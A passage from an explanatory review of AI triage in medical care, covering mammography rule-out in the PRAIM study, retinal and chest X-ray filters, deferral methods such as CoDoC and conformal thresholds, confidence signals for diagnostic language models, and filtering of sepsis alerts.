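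The software gave the tag to 262,055 examinations, 56.7% of the total. Radiologists who used the software spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination, 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds on one that triggered the safety net. The mean was 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 for all others. The tag may not have caused the difference, since a mammogram that software classifies as normal probably also looks normal to a radiologist and takes less time to read. Reading times in the control group would have helped to show whether it did, but the researchers could not measure them.

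### Radiologists chose when to use it

The women in PRAIM were not randomised, because each radiologist chose whether to read each examination in Vara's viewer or in the clinic's ordinary one. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer, and in the control group otherwise.

The researchers had not expected some radiologists to use Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged normal, then switch to the ordinary viewer for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once, which is useful for difficult cases, and because annotations made in different viewers were hard to show together at a consensus conference. This put more of the easy examinations in the AI group, where the software tagged 59.4% as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

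The researchers had to replace their original analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given who read it and whether it had a normal tag, then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. This correction changed the results considerably.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
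| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same recall rate. Before adjustment, its recall rate was 16% higher. Several checks support the adjustment. Also adjusting for age and breast density did not change the result, and the apparent benefit almost vanished when the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention. Still, a result that depends this much on statistical weighting is less certain than one from a randomised trial.

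### The cancers among examinations tagged normal

Because radiologists read the tagged examinations, PRAIM gives a direct count of what they found there.

| | AI group | Control group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 | 262,055 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 | 5,454 | 13,486 |
| Recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 | 3,067 |
| Cancer found | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The 45 cancers were 1.6% of the 2,881 that screening found, and there was about one for every 5,800 tagged examinations. Two radiologists read each tagged examination, which came to roughly 524,000 readings, or 11,600 per cancer. At a mean of 39 seconds each, that is about 126 hours of reading per cancer. Among women with tagged examinations, radiologists recalled 68 for every cancer found, compared with about 6 among women whose examinations had no tag.

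Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would happen if radiologists stopped reading these examinations. They treated every tagged examination in the AI group as a final normal result, which removed the recalls and cancers in the first column of the table, and left the control group unchanged. The AI group still had 16.7% more detected cancers than the control group, and its recall rate was now 15% lower.

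In the simulation, radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms but find more cancers, because the safety net still applies to the examinations they read. The AI group misses 20 cancers by leaving tagged examinations unread, but its total still includes the 204 that radiologists found after accepting an alert. The simulation therefore compares rule-out plus the safety net with double reading that has neither.

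A programme could also keep the safety net and have radiologists continue to read every case. Compared with that option, rule-out misses 20 cancers and finds no additional ones, but it reduces the radiologists' workload and avoids about 1,900 recalls, nearly all of them false alarms. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how the radiologists use the time saved.

Rule-out would also save a smaller share of reading time than of readings. Tagged examinations made up 59% of those in the AI group, but they were quicker to read. Based on the mean reading times above, leaving them unread would save about 46% of the group's reading time. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before, even though cancer would be more than twice as common among them.

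### What PRAIM cannot show without interval cancers

The 45 cancers include only those a radiologist noticed. If the software tagged a mammogram as normal and both readers overlooked a tumour, the result counted as correct in PRAIM. Interval cancers would reveal some of these errors, as they did in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine them after two to three years of follow-up, but their 2025 results do not include them.

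Cancers that both readers overlook don't affect the choice between reading tagged examinations and leaving them unread, because the woman gets a normal result either way. They matter more if the tag made radiologists less careful. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group, where neither reader used Vara's viewer for the reading. With only 20 and 25 cancers and no randomisation, the difference could easily come from chance or from the radiologists' choice of viewer. But if the tag did discourage careful reading, unaided readers would have found more than 20 cancers in the AI group's tagged examinations, and the simulation would make rule-out look safer than it is.

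Follow-up would also help to show whether the additional cancers were worth finding. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women after adjustment. The rate for invasive cancers rose less, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and that increase was not statistically significant. The rate for the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. That fall only just reached significance, and the study compared many subgroups, so it may be due to chance. But a programme that found more harmless tumours and fewer dangerous ones would serve women poorly, and only follow-up data on later cancers can rule this out.

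MASAI has provided this follow-up for reducing the number of readers from two to one. PRAIM's simulation reduces it from two to none, and there is no randomised comparison or interval-cancer data to check the simulation against.

### Photographs of the retina

Rule-out looks weaker outside breast screening. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated it on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had already read every photograph. The researchers worked out what would have happened if the specialists had seen only those scored as positive by software from VUNO, a Korean company listed among the authors' affiliations.

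The software checked for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein in the retina) and age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina). The researchers judged each specialist on the cases where the other two agreed.

| | Photographs still read | Sensitivity, specialists alone | Sensitivity with rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
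| Diabetic retinopathy | 7–8% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 12% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Macular degeneration | 14–17% | 85.7% | 84.5% |

Sensitivity could not have risen in this simulation because the specialists' readings were fixed, so the filter could remove correct diagnoses but not add any. The published figures imply that all three specialists identified diabetic retinopathy on the same 417 photographs, and that the filter would have discarded 15 of them. It would also have discarded 8 of 552 photographs with macular degeneration and none of 305 with a blocked vein.

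The company had used data from other patients to set thresholds meant to catch 99% of cases. For diabetic retinopathy, the filter missed nearly 4% of the cases the specialists agreed on, so its sensitivity was lower in these patients than in those used to set the threshold. A more cautious threshold, set to catch 99.5%, caught most of the missed cases and gave specialists only about one more photograph per hundred to read. For macular degeneration, the same change added several photographs per hundred and caught few of the missed cases.

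Results might be worse in real use than in the simulation. The researchers excluded photographs on which the two reference specialists disagreed (6% to 12% of the total for macular degeneration), and a filter is often most likely to get ambiguous photographs wrong. On the other hand, a specialist with far fewer photographs to read might read each one more carefully, and the simulation could not include this effect because its readings were fixed.

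### Tuberculosis and flags that radiologists may not believe

In Yichang, the main uncertainty is how radiologists would judge the X-rays that the software flagged. The software flagged 229 of 273 tuberculosis patients, including all 70 whom radiologists had identified in their original reports. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* therefore gives a range for how many patients radiologists would find if they read only the flagged X-rays. They would find 70 (25.6%) if they judged those X-rays as they did before, and all 229 (83.9%) if they accepted every correct flag. In both cases they would read 85.5% fewer X-rays.

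Radiologists would have some reason to distrust the flags, because only 1.7% of flagged patients had confirmed tuberculosis, or about 58 false alarms for every correct flag. The software's score could help them choose among the flags. The third of flagged patients who scored above 0.75 accounted for 189 of the 229 correct flags, and about one in 24 of these patients had the disease.

The radiologists may have missed fewer cases than their low figure suggests. The researchers searched each report's conclusion for terms such as "tuberculosis", so a radiologist who described a suspicious shadow without naming the disease counted as having missed it. Some X-rays were also taken up to six months before the diagnosis, when there may have been less to see.

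Because the study was retrospective, no radiologist saw a flag and judged whether it was correct. The workload saving can be counted directly, but the share of patients found could be anywhere from a quarter to more than four-fifths.

### Chest X-rays with nothing wrong

A broader use of rule-out is to have software set aside every chest X-ray that shows no abnormality of any kind. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of this in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8% and the pooled specificity was 94.8%, but the confidence interval for specificity ran from 53% to 99.7%. The reviewers conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

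The individual studies have little in common. The percentages below come from the counts in the review.

| X-rays from | Total | Set aside | Abnormal X-rays set aside | Share of all abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive screening in Moscow | 575,549 | 55% | 290 | 0.1% |
| Several sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 33% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 72% | 749 | 4% |
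| Health screening in South Korea | 5,887 | 43% | 18 | 3% |
| Hospitals in the Netherlands | 1,670 | 53% | 18 | 8% |
| Hospitals in Denmark | 1,529 | 9% | 10 | 1% |

The Indian software set aside almost all the X-rays and missed a third of the abnormal ones. Its negative predictive value was still 99.9%, because only 3,033 of more than a million X-rays were abnormal. The Danish software missed very few abnormalities but reduced the reading workload by less than a tenth.

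The Moscow study, by members of the review team, has the best results but needs the most caution. It reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays and counts 45% of a preventive screening population as abnormal, though the review elsewhere gives the usual range for chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. This may be because the study counted as abnormal every X-ray the software did not clear, which would make the specificity meaningless. Vasilev and colleagues also conclude that the software does better in general populations (99.9% sensitivity) than in hospitals (96.2%). But only three of the studies used general populations, and the Indian and South Korean ones had sensitivities of 67% and 97%, so the higher figure depends on the Moscow study.

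Comparisons with radiologists provide a better argument for this kind of rule-out. In the Danish study, the software flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the original radiology reports had identified 72.3%, which suggests that some abnormalities are missed even when radiologists read every image. But the software and the radiologists may miss different abnormalities. In the LungIMPACT trial, radiologists noticed an abnormality on 22 X-rays of lung cancer patients that the software had labelled normal, and under rule-out no radiologist would have seen those images.

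### Why rule-out suits some scans better than others

Breast screening has two advantages over most of these uses. Cancer is rare among the women screened, and the mammogram is used to answer only one main question.

A filter with constant accuracy misses more patients and saves less work when disease is more common. Vasilev and colleagues applied the combined sensitivity and specificity from their review to 10,000 chest X-rays at three prevalence levels.

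| Abnormal X-rays | Normal X-rays set aside | Abnormal X-rays set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,461 | Fewer than 1 |
| 45% | 5,214 | 99 |
| 85% | 1,422 | 187 |

In the first row, almost no one is harmed and radiologists avoid nearly all the reading. In the last row, about one in nine of the X-rays that nobody reads is abnormal. In practice, accuracy would also differ between healthy people who attend screening and hospital patients, many of whom have old scars, implants or several diseases at once, which make a normal result harder to recognise.

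When a disease is rare, most flags are false, and the Indian X-rays show that rarity does not make a model more accurate. In Yichang, only 0.3% of patients had confirmed tuberculosis and nearly all the flags were false, so radiologists using the software in practice might stop trusting it. PRAIM handled this better by using separate thresholds for tagging a mammogram as normal and for raising an alert, so mammograms that the software could not confidently call normal were not automatically treated as suspicious.

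Software can rule out more cases when it looks for only one disease, because it must exclude every disease it looks for before a case can go unread. In the retinal study, specialists still had to read between 7% and 17% of the photographs when the filter looked for one disease. When it looked for all three together, they had to read between 28% and 30%, because a positive score for any one disease sent the photograph to them.

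Diseases the software does not look for are a harder problem. The software in Seoul did not look for glaucoma, for example. The combined filter there discarded 12 photographs that should have gone to a specialist, including 7 that specialists had labelled as macular degeneration. Three of those 7 showed damage of a kind caused by severe short-sightedness. The specialists had probably chosen the nearest category because their form had no box for other abnormalities. The software may have correctly ruled out macular degeneration in these patients, but their retinas were damaged, and under rule-out nobody would have looked at their photographs.

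If a patient has a disease the software does not look for, ranking only makes the patient wait longer, whereas under rule-out nobody reads the scan. Even software that covers 26 findings on an abdominal CT cannot safely remove a scan from the reading list when none of the 26 is present, because the patient may have a finding it does not cover.

Developers can try to avoid the gap by training a model to recognise normal scans instead of listing diseases. Most of the chest X-ray studies took roughly this approach, but their definitions of normal differed, and the number of abnormalities they counted ranged from 9 to 75. A strict definition also leaves few scans to remove. The Danish software cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, and most of the patients in that study had something abnormal on their X-ray.

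## Deferral: accepting confident outputs and sending the rest to a clinician

Rule-out lets only normal results stand without human reading. Deferral extends this to any output, including a diagnosis of disease. The hospital accepts outputs that seem reliable without clinician review and passes the other cases to a clinician. This requires a reliability score for each output, and the number of errors accepted depends on how well that score separates right answers from wrong ones.

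### When a model should withhold its answer

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine can either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs a smaller amount, c. If the machine's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should answer only when

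p ≥ 1 − c

If accepting a wrong diagnosis does 20 times as much harm as using a clinician's time for a review, the model should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. Researchers now call this approach selective prediction.

When errors are heavily penalized, a weak model may produce almost no answers worth accepting. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) tested language models that answer questions by searching a database of patient records. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from one to nine times the reward for a right one, so by Chow's reasoning an answer should have been accepted only with at least 50% confidence at the lowest penalty and 90% at the highest. Without a filter, 54% of the answers from the strongest model, GPT-4o, were right. At the lowest penalty, a confidence filter let it answer 55% of the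 questions with 69% accuracy. When the penalty was four or nine times the reward, the filter accepted few or no answers.

Hospitals rarely know exactly how much harm an error would do. They can instead plot the error rate among accepted cases against the share of cases accepted, and choose a point on the curve. The table uses figures from *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) to show such a curve for a language model that diagnosed 551 emergency patients. The 79% is an estimate based on the paper's computing costs.

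| Share of diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 2% |
| 79% | 5% |
| 100% | 16% |

With a useless reliability score, the error rate would be about 16% in every row.

### Learning where the clinician is better

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, as if clinicians were equally good at every case. Clinicians also make mistakes, and sending them a case doesn't help if they are more likely than the model to get it wrong.

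*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, recorded who was right when readers and software disagreed about a mammogram. The software was right in 55% of disagreements with consultants and 67% of disagreements with junior residents. Always siding with the human reader would therefore have been wrong more often than right, especially with junior residents.

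In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which a model is trained to take account of the accuracy of the person it defers to as well as its own. The best-known medical version is CoDoC, which a team mainly from Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier version of that paper.

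CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, which matters because hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial product. It learns from past cases where the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. For each score, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then defers cases in the range of scores where the clinicians did better. The hospital chooses how much weight to give to finding disease versus avoiding false alarms.

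A simpler method is to try many thresholds and keep the ones that worked best on past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many thresholds can fit them equally well but perform differently on new cases. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid this. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large sets of past cases, but CoDoC did better with a small one.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months.

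| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the last row, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and the number of women recalled fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. As in the retinal study, the researchers reused existing readings, so no radiologist worked with CoDoC.

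The gain was less consistent for tuberculosis. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it did not improve the two most accurate systems. To find out whether a better deferral rule would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test cases and defer up to ten ranges of scores. Even then, CoDoC barely beat the software alone. Radiologists may have been right about some X-rays that the software got wrong, but CoDoC could not identify those X-rays from the software's scores.

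CoDoC also needs clinicians' opinions on the kinds of cases where it will later accept the model's output. Once a hospital starts using it, clinicians stop reading those cases, so the hospital can't update the comparison between the model and clinicians unless it has clinicians read a sample.

### Predicting disagreement

Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, proposed a filter that predicts whether the radiologist will disagree with the model. It sorts each possible finding on a chest X-ray into one of four groups:

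- If it predicts disagreement about an urgent finding, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report.
- If it predicts disagreement about a less urgent finding, the finding appears in a list that the radiologist can add to the report.
- If it predicts agreement that a finding is present, the finding goes into the report automatically, and the radiologist can remove it.
- If it predicts agreement that a finding is absent, the finding stays hidden unless the radiologist searches for it.

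The radiologist still looks at every X-ray, so the design auto-accepts individual findings rather than whole cases. The design also factors in how serious a finding is, which a reliability score alone does not measure.

The researchers tested the idea on records of 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital, where the radiologist and the software disagreed about a finding 6.5% of the time on average. They estimated that the filter would reduce the review burden by 4.8% if it caught 80% of disagreements and wrongly predicted disagreement in 3% of the other cases. If that 3% rose to 10%, the burden would be 12% higher than without the filter. Disagreements are rare, so even a low rate of false predictions produces many unnecessary questions.

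These estimates are for a hypothetical filter, whose predictions Sanchez and colleagues simulated with weighted coin flips. They also guessed how long each step takes. One radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays and could see the software's findings while writing the reports. Some of the recorded agreement with the software may therefore have been automation bias, and a filter trained on it would learn to auto-accept the errors that this radiologist tended to overlook.

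Newer work on language models adds the option of waiting for more information. *DoC* (2026) trained a model to follow a conversation between emergency staff and a patient and decide at each point whether to wait or commit to a diagnosis. On 60 simulated conversations, the model was right more often than a clinician after 30% of the conversation (70% against 62%) but less often at the end (80% against 90%).

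*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more evidence from passing the case to a clinician. It used synthetic cases and did not score deferrals as right or wrong, because no clinically validated standard exists for when a model should defer.

### Four measures of a language model's confidence

Image models usually give a score with each finding, but language models write their diagnoses as text, so developers need another way to estimate how reliable those diagnoses are. Qiu and colleagues compared four signals of reliability on the same 551 emergency cases by measuring, for each signal, how many diagnoses were right in the half of cases with the highest scores.

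| Signal | How it works | Extra computing | Accuracy in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Averages the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text in its diagnosis | Almost none | 89.8% |
| Self-reported confidence | Asks the model to write a number between 0 and 1 | One short query | Unclear because of ties |
| Agreement across runs | Repeats the whole consultation five times and compares the diagnoses | Four more consultations | 98.9% |
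| Evidence check | Scores whether the evidence collected is enough for a diagnosis | Under 1% of a consultation | 98.9% |

Token probability did little better than accepting every diagnosis, which would have given 84% accuracy. Token probability partly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a common phrase can be the wrong diagnosis.

The model's self-reported number was 1.0 or 0.95 for more than 60% of patients, so no threshold could separate the top half without splitting a large group of ties. The number in this comparison referred to the strength of the evidence, but Qiu and colleagues say that stated confidence in a diagnosis often clusters in the same way.

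In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) had earlier used a different model on these cases and found that agreement was the best of the signals they tried. When a correct and an incorrect diagnosis were picked at random, the correct one had the higher agreement score 86% of the time and the higher token probability 75% of the time. The filter accepted 49.4% of cases, and 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct.

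*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a faster alternative to repeating a consultation five times. The system chooses from lists of options, rather than writing out a diagnosis, and gives every option a probability. Its confidence after a single run separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as agreement across five runs of a conventional language model. A run took about two seconds, compared with more than 90 for the language models.

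Asking a model whether its own answer is correct seems to work much less well, at least for images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers when checking them. They were also more likely to accept their own errors than errors by other models.

Even when the first answer was hidden and the model answered the question again from scratch, it repeated its original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of the cases it had got wrong. To check a claim about a scan, the model has to interpret the same image again, so checking may be no easier than answering. Jin and colleagues instead had the model identify one visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. With this test,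 the share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best rival method that did not rely on the first answer.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A good reliability score still needs a threshold. Conformal methods use past cases to choose one with a statistical guarantee. The model lists every diagnosis that scores above the threshold, which the hospital sets so that the list will include the true diagnosis for, say, at least 95% of future patients on average. The hospital can then accept cases with only one diagnosis on the list and send the others to a clinician.

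The guarantee holds only if future cases are exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means they come from the same mix of patients, equipment and practices. A new scanner or a change in the patients the hospital treats can invalidate the guarantee.

The guarantee also applies to all patients as a group, not specifically to those whose diagnoses the hospital accepts. If 60 of every 100 patients have a single diagnosis on their list, all five permitted errors could be among those 60, which would make the error rate in the accepted group 8.3%. To get assurance about the accepted cases, a hospital has to test them directly.

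### Accepting half of 551 diagnoses

Qiu and colleagues built such a test into their method, which uses Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. The model generates questions for a simulated patient and requests for examinations and tests, with results taken from the records of a real patient at a Boston hospital. After at most ten rounds, it outputs a diagnosis.

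The software then hides the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, leaving only the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. The same model rates how sufficient this evidence is for a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". Hiding the reasoning prevents a plausible but wrong argument from influencing the rating.

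The model doesn't write its rating. The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each level and combines them into one score:

S = 0·p₁ + 0.25·p₂ + 0.5·p₃ + 0.75·p₄ + 1·p₅

Before this step, it corrects for any tendency of the model to favour certain levels regardless of the evidence, which it measures by asking the model to rate blank or meaningless text. Because the score is continuous, it eliminated ties among the 551 patients.

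The hospital sets the threshold by running the method on 300 past cases and taking the median score, then keeps that threshold for future patients. The method may auto-accept diagnoses only if it is very likely that at least 95% of those above the threshold are right. To check this, the researchers calculate a lower confidence bound on the accuracy (the one-sided 95% Wilson bound) and require it to reach 95%. An observed accuracy of 95% is not enough, because with a limited number of cases it could be due to luck.

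With 150 accepted cases, three errors give a lower bound of 95.1%, which passes, and four give 94.2%, which fails. At this sample size, the method therefore needs an observed accuracy of 98% to support a claim of 95%. With fewer than 52 accepted cases, it would fail even if every diagnosis were right.

If the single run fails, the hospital can try again with agreement across five runs. If that also fails, the method accepts no outputs, and a clinician reviews every case.

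When the researchers ranked all 551 patients, 3 of the 276 diagnoses in the top half were wrong. The other 275 went to review and included 85 of the model's 88 misdiagnoses. Accepting half the cases at random would have let through about 44 misdiagnoses.

No clinician reviewed the 275 cases, so it is unclear how many of the 85 errors a clinician would have corrected. Bao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 patients from largely the same set. Clinicians may do worse on the cases the filter sends them, because those cases have the weakest evidence.

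### Patients for whom the method accepted nothing

Qiu and colleagues repeated the test on other groups of patients. For each group, they simulated 200 deployments by randomly dividing the cases into one set for choosing the threshold and another for checking the result.

| Patients | Accuracy in the top half, single run | Simulations that deferred every case |
|---|---|---|
| 551 with seven acute conditions | 98.9% | 1% |
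| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | 0.5% |
| 274 from nine groups of specialties | 55.5% | 100% |
| 181 with liver cancer, full records | 98.9% | 72% |
| The same 181, without radiologists' conclusions | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| The same 181, without imaging reports | 84.6% | 100% |

For abdominal pain, most simulations failed the test with a single run and passed with five. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, with ambiguous ultrasound findings. The model gave the wrong diagnosis in the first run and the right one in the next four. The evidence check had scored the case highly because the evidence was sufficient. It could not detect that the model had misread the evidence, because the diagnosis is not one of its inputs.

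In the mixed group, the model was too inaccurate for any filter to help. It diagnosed fewer than half of the patients correctly, and the method deferred every case even when the researchers lowered the target to 90%. Two stronger models raised the accuracy of the top half to 81% and 86%, still short of the target. For one patient with tuberculosis of the central nervous system, three of the five runs found a positive tuberculosis test, but each gave a different wrong diagnosis.

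The liver cancer results have two separate explanations. With full records, the method often deferred everything because only 60 of the cases used to set the threshold scored above it, so few that a single error was enough for the threshold to fail. Without the radiologists' conclusions or the imaging reports, the model lacked important evidence, and several patients had high scores but the same wrong diagnosis in most or all of the runs.

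Repeating a consultation helps when errors come from chance, as with the gallbladder patient, because most runs will avoid a mistake that one run makes. It can't supply a missing scan result. Each run is equally likely to be misled by the remaining information, so high agreement then means only that the runs consistently make the same error.

A hospital that passes the test can also lose its margin of safety later if its mix of cases changes. The study included two types of liver cancer, and the model was worse at recognising the rarer one, which usually makes up 10% to 15% of cases. In simulated groups where that share was 20% or more, accuracy among accepted diagnoses approached or fell below 95%, even with full records.

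### Correcting stated confidence

Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, use a language model's self-reported confidence but correct it first. The task is to judge whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is malignant. The model doesn't receive the image. It reads a sentence that describes the nodule's size, position, edge, texture and other features, based on radiologists' ratings, and states a confidence, c. The software converts this into a probability:

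p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Aℓ + B)), where ℓ = ln(c / (1 − c))

The researchers use Platt scaling, a standard method, to choose A and B so that the probabilities match the results of past cases as closely as possible. If only 80% of nodules with a stated confidence of 95% turn out to be malignant, the corrected probability will be close to 80%.

The software accepts the language model's answer when p is at most 0.22 or at least 0.78. It sends the other nodules to a specialised image model, not to a clinician. Across 955 nodules, the language model handled 76.5% and the image model the rest. The combination was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for the image model alone. Without the correction, the software would have accepted only 65.5% of the language model's answers.

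Islam and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate of the whole system. It is the error rate in a test set plus a margin for chance:

error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With 191 cases and a 5% risk, the margin is 8.9 percentage points. The limit in the worst of the five test sets was 25.6%, so the proof rules out only error rates above about one in four. This error rate counts missed cancers and false alarms together.

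Correcting the probabilities does not guarantee good deferral. In this dataset 55% of the nodules counted as malignant, so a model that gave every nodule a 55% probability of malignancy would be perfectly calibrated, but its identical scores could not show which nodules needed a second opinion.

The test was also easier than clinical work. The researchers excluded nodules that radiologists had on balance rated as neither benign nor malignant, the ones that most need deferral. The labels were radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results. A radiologist must also rate each nodule before the language model can judge it, so the design saves less of the radiologist's time than the 76.5% suggests.

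### When the model is confident and wrong

All of these filters depend on the errors that matter getting low scores. For emergency diagnoses, most errors did. The evidence check sent 85 of 88 errors to review, and Decision2Care sent 67 of 71. Decision2Care accepted 269 of 546 diagnoses, and 4 of those 269 were wrong.

The studies by Zhang, Qiu and Bao and their colleagues had similar results, with each filter accepting about half the cases with an accuracy of 98.5% to 98.9%. But their main tests used records from the same Boston hospital, and many of the patients overlap, so the results are weak evidence of how such filters would perform elsewhere.

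The overall accuracy also depends heavily on easy cases. Of the 269 diagnoses that Decision2Care accepted, 130 were for patients with appendicitis, and all 130 were right. The 4 errors were among the other 139, an error rate of 2.9%, compared with 1.5% overall. At a hospital with fewer appendicitis patients, Decision2Care would accept fewer diagnoses or make more errors among those it accepted.

Bao and colleagues traced each of the four errors to a single imaging report. The system's confidence in its diagnosis was between 0.23 and 0.47 before the report and between 0.72 and 0.85 after it, above the threshold of 0.70. When the researchers removed the report, the system gave the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. Confidence measured how strongly the evidence seemed to point to a diagnosis, so one misleading report could move a case from review to acceptance.

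The researchers then tested this by replacing the decisive test results with normal ones. The share of diagnoses accepted fell from about half to 4.2%, which is mostly reassuring, but about one in six of those still accepted was wrong.

Some outputs counted as confident errors may reflect mistakes in the records. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose record said diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall. The model repeatedly diagnosed a different inflammation, which matched the radiologist's report but had no billing code of its own. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases and judged the model's diagnosis valid in 4.4%, even though it differed from the record.

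A reliability score also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. A diagnosis of strained muscle may be 97% likely to be right, but a hospital would probably still want a clinician to review it if the other 3% of patients have a clot in the lungs. Chow's rule can allow for this if the hospital assigns a higher penalty to dangerous errors. Qiu and colleagues used the same 95% target for every diagnosis, so a missed emergency counted the same as a harmless mix-up.

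None of these tests affected a patient's care. The emergency patients each had one of a few diseases, and Qiu and colleagues left out 23 with pancreatic cancer because the diagnosis depends heavily on imaging. In live use, a filter would also be used on people with other diseases or none. The tests also did not cover other uses of language models, such as drafting replies to patients' messages, or how clinicians would respond to knowing that the model had deferred. Qiu and colleagues counted computing time but not the clinician's time. As with rule-out, accepting half the cases would probably save less than half the work.

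## Filtering alerts and messages

Ranking, rule-out and deferral usually sort each case once, but software that monitors inpatients scores the same patients repeatedly. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the electronic record system that Epic sells to US hospitals, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score crosses the hospital's threshold, an alert interrupts a clinician. A scan moved down a radiologist's list still waits to be read, but no clinician is assigned to review the scores that stayed below the threshold.

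Repeated scoring also increases the number of false alarms. A patient who stays a full day gets 96 scores. If each score had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, 62% of patients without sepsis would set off at least one alert a day. The real figure would be lower because successive scores for one patient are usually similar, but a low error rate per score can still produce more alerts than a ward's staff can handle.

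### Five ways to send fewer alerts

| Control | How it reduces alerts | Finding it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Sends an alert only above a chosen score | An illness that produces a moderate score |
| Cap per shift | Stops after a set number of alerts to each clinician | A patient who gets worse late in a busy shift |
| Silencing repeats | Holds back further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first | An illness that begins soon after a false alarm |
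| Merging | Combines several alerts about one patient | A second problem, if the clinician deals with the first and closes the message |
| Routing by role | Sends the alert to the nurse, doctor or pharmacist best placed to act | Any finding sent to someone who cannot act on it or assumes a colleague will |

A cap can block an important alert. If a nurse's limit is ten and the software sends the first ten, it drops the eleventh even if that patient has the highest score of the night. Sending only the ten highest would avoid this, but that requires knowing the scores from later in the shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that sepsis alerts were most frequent just after admission at all four US health systems in the study, so a surge in admissions could use up the limit.

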